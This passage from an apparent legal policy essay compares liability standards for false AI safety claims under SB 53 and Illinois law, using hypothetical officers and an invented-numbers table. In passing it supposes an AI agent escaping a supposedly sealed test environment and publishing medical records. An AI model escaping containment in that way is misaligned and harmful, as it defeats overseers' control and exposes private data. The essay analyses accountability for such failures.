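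But a knowledge rule rewards ignorance. Courts might find that Officer B had knowledge because B canceled the audit, but they probably wouldn't find the same of an executive who habitually left the logs to subordinates. Officer C would probably escape liability too, because C thought the claim was more likely true than false.

A recklessness rule would cover both B and C, and it would be easy to comply with, since C would only have to disclose the six connections. Researchers who are sincerely wrong would still not be liable.

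The Supreme Court has used a recklessness standard to protect speech in other areas. Since 1964, public officials who sue for defamation have had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court said that reckless disregard means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. It acknowledged the objection that this test "puts a premium on ignorance", but accepted that drawback so that people would not be afraid to criticize officials.

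That trade-off is less attractive for safety claims, because somebody who criticizes an official often can't find out what happened, whereas an AI company can look at its own logs. A recklessness rule also rewards D's habit, since a person who quickly settles every doubt in favor of the convenient answer has no doubts left to disclose.

Under a negligence rule, D would have a reason to ask the engineer, and a court could decide the case without working out what D believed. The difficulties are hindsight bias and the lack of agreement on how much checking is enough.

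The other common objection is that companies will stop talking about risk. When SB 53 passed, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the clause gives companies "an incentive" to avoid the subject. The commenter thought that saying nothing in interviews and posts was probably safest, and that the problem would be worse for people who disagree with prevailing opinion.

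This worry is serious because the public learns a lot from remarks like Evan Hubinger's that AI could kill everyone. The clause shouldn't penalize that remark, since expert estimates vary so widely that a court could hardly call his estimate unreasonable. But a cautious company lawyer might ask staff not to say such things.

I doubt that silence is the main danger, for two reasons. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so they can't avoid the subject completely. And Anthropic published its grim warnings to investors about ten months after the clause took effect, though securities law gave it a strong reason to.

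Vagueness seems a more likely result. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (June 2026) advised companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a technical definition. Following that advice would make safety claims less informative. But they also told companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, which is what a negligence rule is supposed to encourage.

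Strict liability would give companies more reason to be vague, because any specific claim would carry a risk even if they had checked it thoroughly. They might drop specific claims such as "sealed environments" from their safety pages and keep vague ones such as "We take safety extremely seriously." Strict liability does put the cost of a false claim on the company that profited from it. It also avoids the problem of hindsight, since a court wouldn't have to decide what the company should have foreseen. Section 11 of the Securities Act shows that a strict rule can work, but regulators also dictate much of what a registration statement must contain, so a company that wants to sell shares can't respond by saying nothing.

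Some members of Congress want more liability for AI products. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate products liability bill, defines an express warranty to include any "material, positive statement", according to Congress.wiki. Sellers are usually liable for breaking a warranty even if they believed it, so a similar rule for AI could make the company liable to its customers for the word "sealed" whatever its officers thought. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

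### A hundred false statements

Invented numbers can show how the standards compare. Suppose AI companies publish 100 false safety claims, 10 approved by officers like A, 10 by those like B, 20 by those like C, 40 by those like D and 20 by those like E. A knowledge rule covers A and B (because willful blindness counts as knowledge), a recklessness rule adds C, and a negligence rule adds D.

A lower standard is also easier to prove. Assume that when an officer really had the required state of mind, the state wins 30% of cases under a knowledge rule, 50% under recklessness and 70% under negligence. Under strict liability, it wins 90% of all cases and loses the rest because it can't prove that the claim was false or material. Assume also that courts wrongly penalize careful officers like E in 5% of cases under a knowledge rule, 10% under recklessness and, because of hindsight bias, 30% under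 negligence.

| Standard | Officers covered | Officers A to D penalized | Careful officers (E) penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A, B | 6 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| Recklessness | A, B, C | 20 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Negligence | A, B, C, D | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Strict liability | Everyone | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |

On these assumptions, moving from recklessness to negligence penalizes 36 more officers who were careless or worse and only 4 more who were careful. Moving from negligence to strict liability penalizes another 16 who were careless or worse and another 12 who were careful. The state wins against 7 of the 10 lying officers like A under negligence, but only 3 under a knowledge rule, because negligence doesn't require it to prove that they were lying.

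Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 officers like D had investigated carefully, leaving 10 like D and 50 like E. A recklessness standard would then penalize 20 culpable officers and 5 careful ones, while a negligence standard would penalize 35 and 15. The stricter standard would penalize 15 more culpable officers but also 10 more careful ones, a much worse trade-off than before.

The case for negligence therefore depends heavily on how many false claims come from motivated belief and how many from bad luck. Nobody has measured this at AI companies. Schrand and Zechman found that most misstatements in their sample began with optimism, which suggests that officers like D may be common, but they didn't separate careless optimists from careful ones.

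The table also leaves out officers like D whom courts mistake for C. It counts only false statements, so its numbers would be the same even if a negligence rule kept 50 companies from publishing true and useful warnings.

Different standards for different kinds of statement would probably work best. Negligence suits checkable claims about a company's own tests and safeguards, because the company has the records and can limit its claims to what they support. For forecasts and estimates of catastrophic risk, where experts disagree and there is little to check, recklessness is a better fit. SB 53 applies one test to both kinds of statement. A court could still protect companies in a similar way by treating any estimate within the range of expert opinion as reasonable, but a company can't be sure a court will do this when it publishes an estimate.

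### Rules that don't depend on belief

Legislators could also avoid much of this argument by requiring companies to do things that leave a dated record. The most direct option is a duty to investigate, such as having an engineer outside the product team trace every unexplained connection before the company calls a test environment sealed. D's company would then have broken the law by skipping that step, however sincere D was. This resembles Sarch's duty to take reasonable steps to find out, except that with a fixed list of steps, companies would know in advance what is reasonable. But the list could go out of date quickly, and companies might do only what it requires.

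SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own commitments. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, so promising only "appropriate review" carries less risk of a penalty than promising to trace every connection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the law sets no standards for these commitments and provides no way to verify that companies keep them. SB 53 also doesn't require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

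Illinois deals with part of that complaint through outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, and the auditor must report any significant departures from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

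An audit like this could expose D's mistake if D's company had promised to investigate unusual connections. It would also make later claims easier to judge, because a company that repeats a statement after an auditor has contradicted it can hardly say it acted reasonably. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who checks a vague framework may find nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act would go further and require the largest developers to use federally licensed verifiers at least every six months.

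Records of dissent could make it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. In Illinois, a large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer accused in a report doesn't see it. Pao and colleagues describe a similar rule in Connecticut, and warn that investors could use such reports to argue that a company knew its public statements were false. That prospect might make executives take the reports seriously, but it might also lead companies to discourage frank reports. The rule would be more useful if executives had to record why they rejected a warning. D would then have to write down the logging-fault theory before the escape, when a colleague could still challenge it.

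Incident reports are of limited help. Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that one has happened, so D couldn't avoid reporting by explaining the facts away. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report an escaped agent that published medical records but did nothing on the law's list of incidents.

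Whistleblowers can supply evidence that regulators don't know to ask for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that employees can now report large developers that make materially false statements about their frameworks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that employees who report a catastrophic risk need more than a good-faith belief in it. That objection is weaker for false safety claims, because employees can also report a violation of the disclosure rules without showing that many people might die. A more important gap is that legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. An outside specialist hired to try to break out of a company's test environments could know that those environments leaked, but SB 53 would not protect them for saying so.

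In the original example, better evidence of this kind might raise the success rate under a recklessness rule from 50% to 80%. The state would then win against 32 of the 40 officers like A, B and C, up from 20. The new evidence would do little about officers like D, but if it also showed courts which officers had been careful, fewer officers like E would lose.

Finally, legislators could use a low standard for liability and vary the penalty with the state of mind. A careless company might only have to correct its statement publicly, while a reckless one would pay a fine and a dishonest one would pay much more. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for emergency orders that restrict dangerous models. Any violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, but only willful violations could bring prison, for up to ten years. Courts would still have to decide whether D was lying,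 but a mistake would affect only the size of the penalty.

The three state laws require courts to base penalties on the severity of the violation, so a judge could already punish a lie more harshly than a mistake. But the maximum penalties are too low for this to matter much. Suppose a product would earn $2 million a week and an audit would delay its release by three weeks. Skipping the audit would bring in $6 million sooner, some of which might otherwise have gone to a rival. Even if the company were certain to pay California's $1 million maximum, it might still skip the audit.
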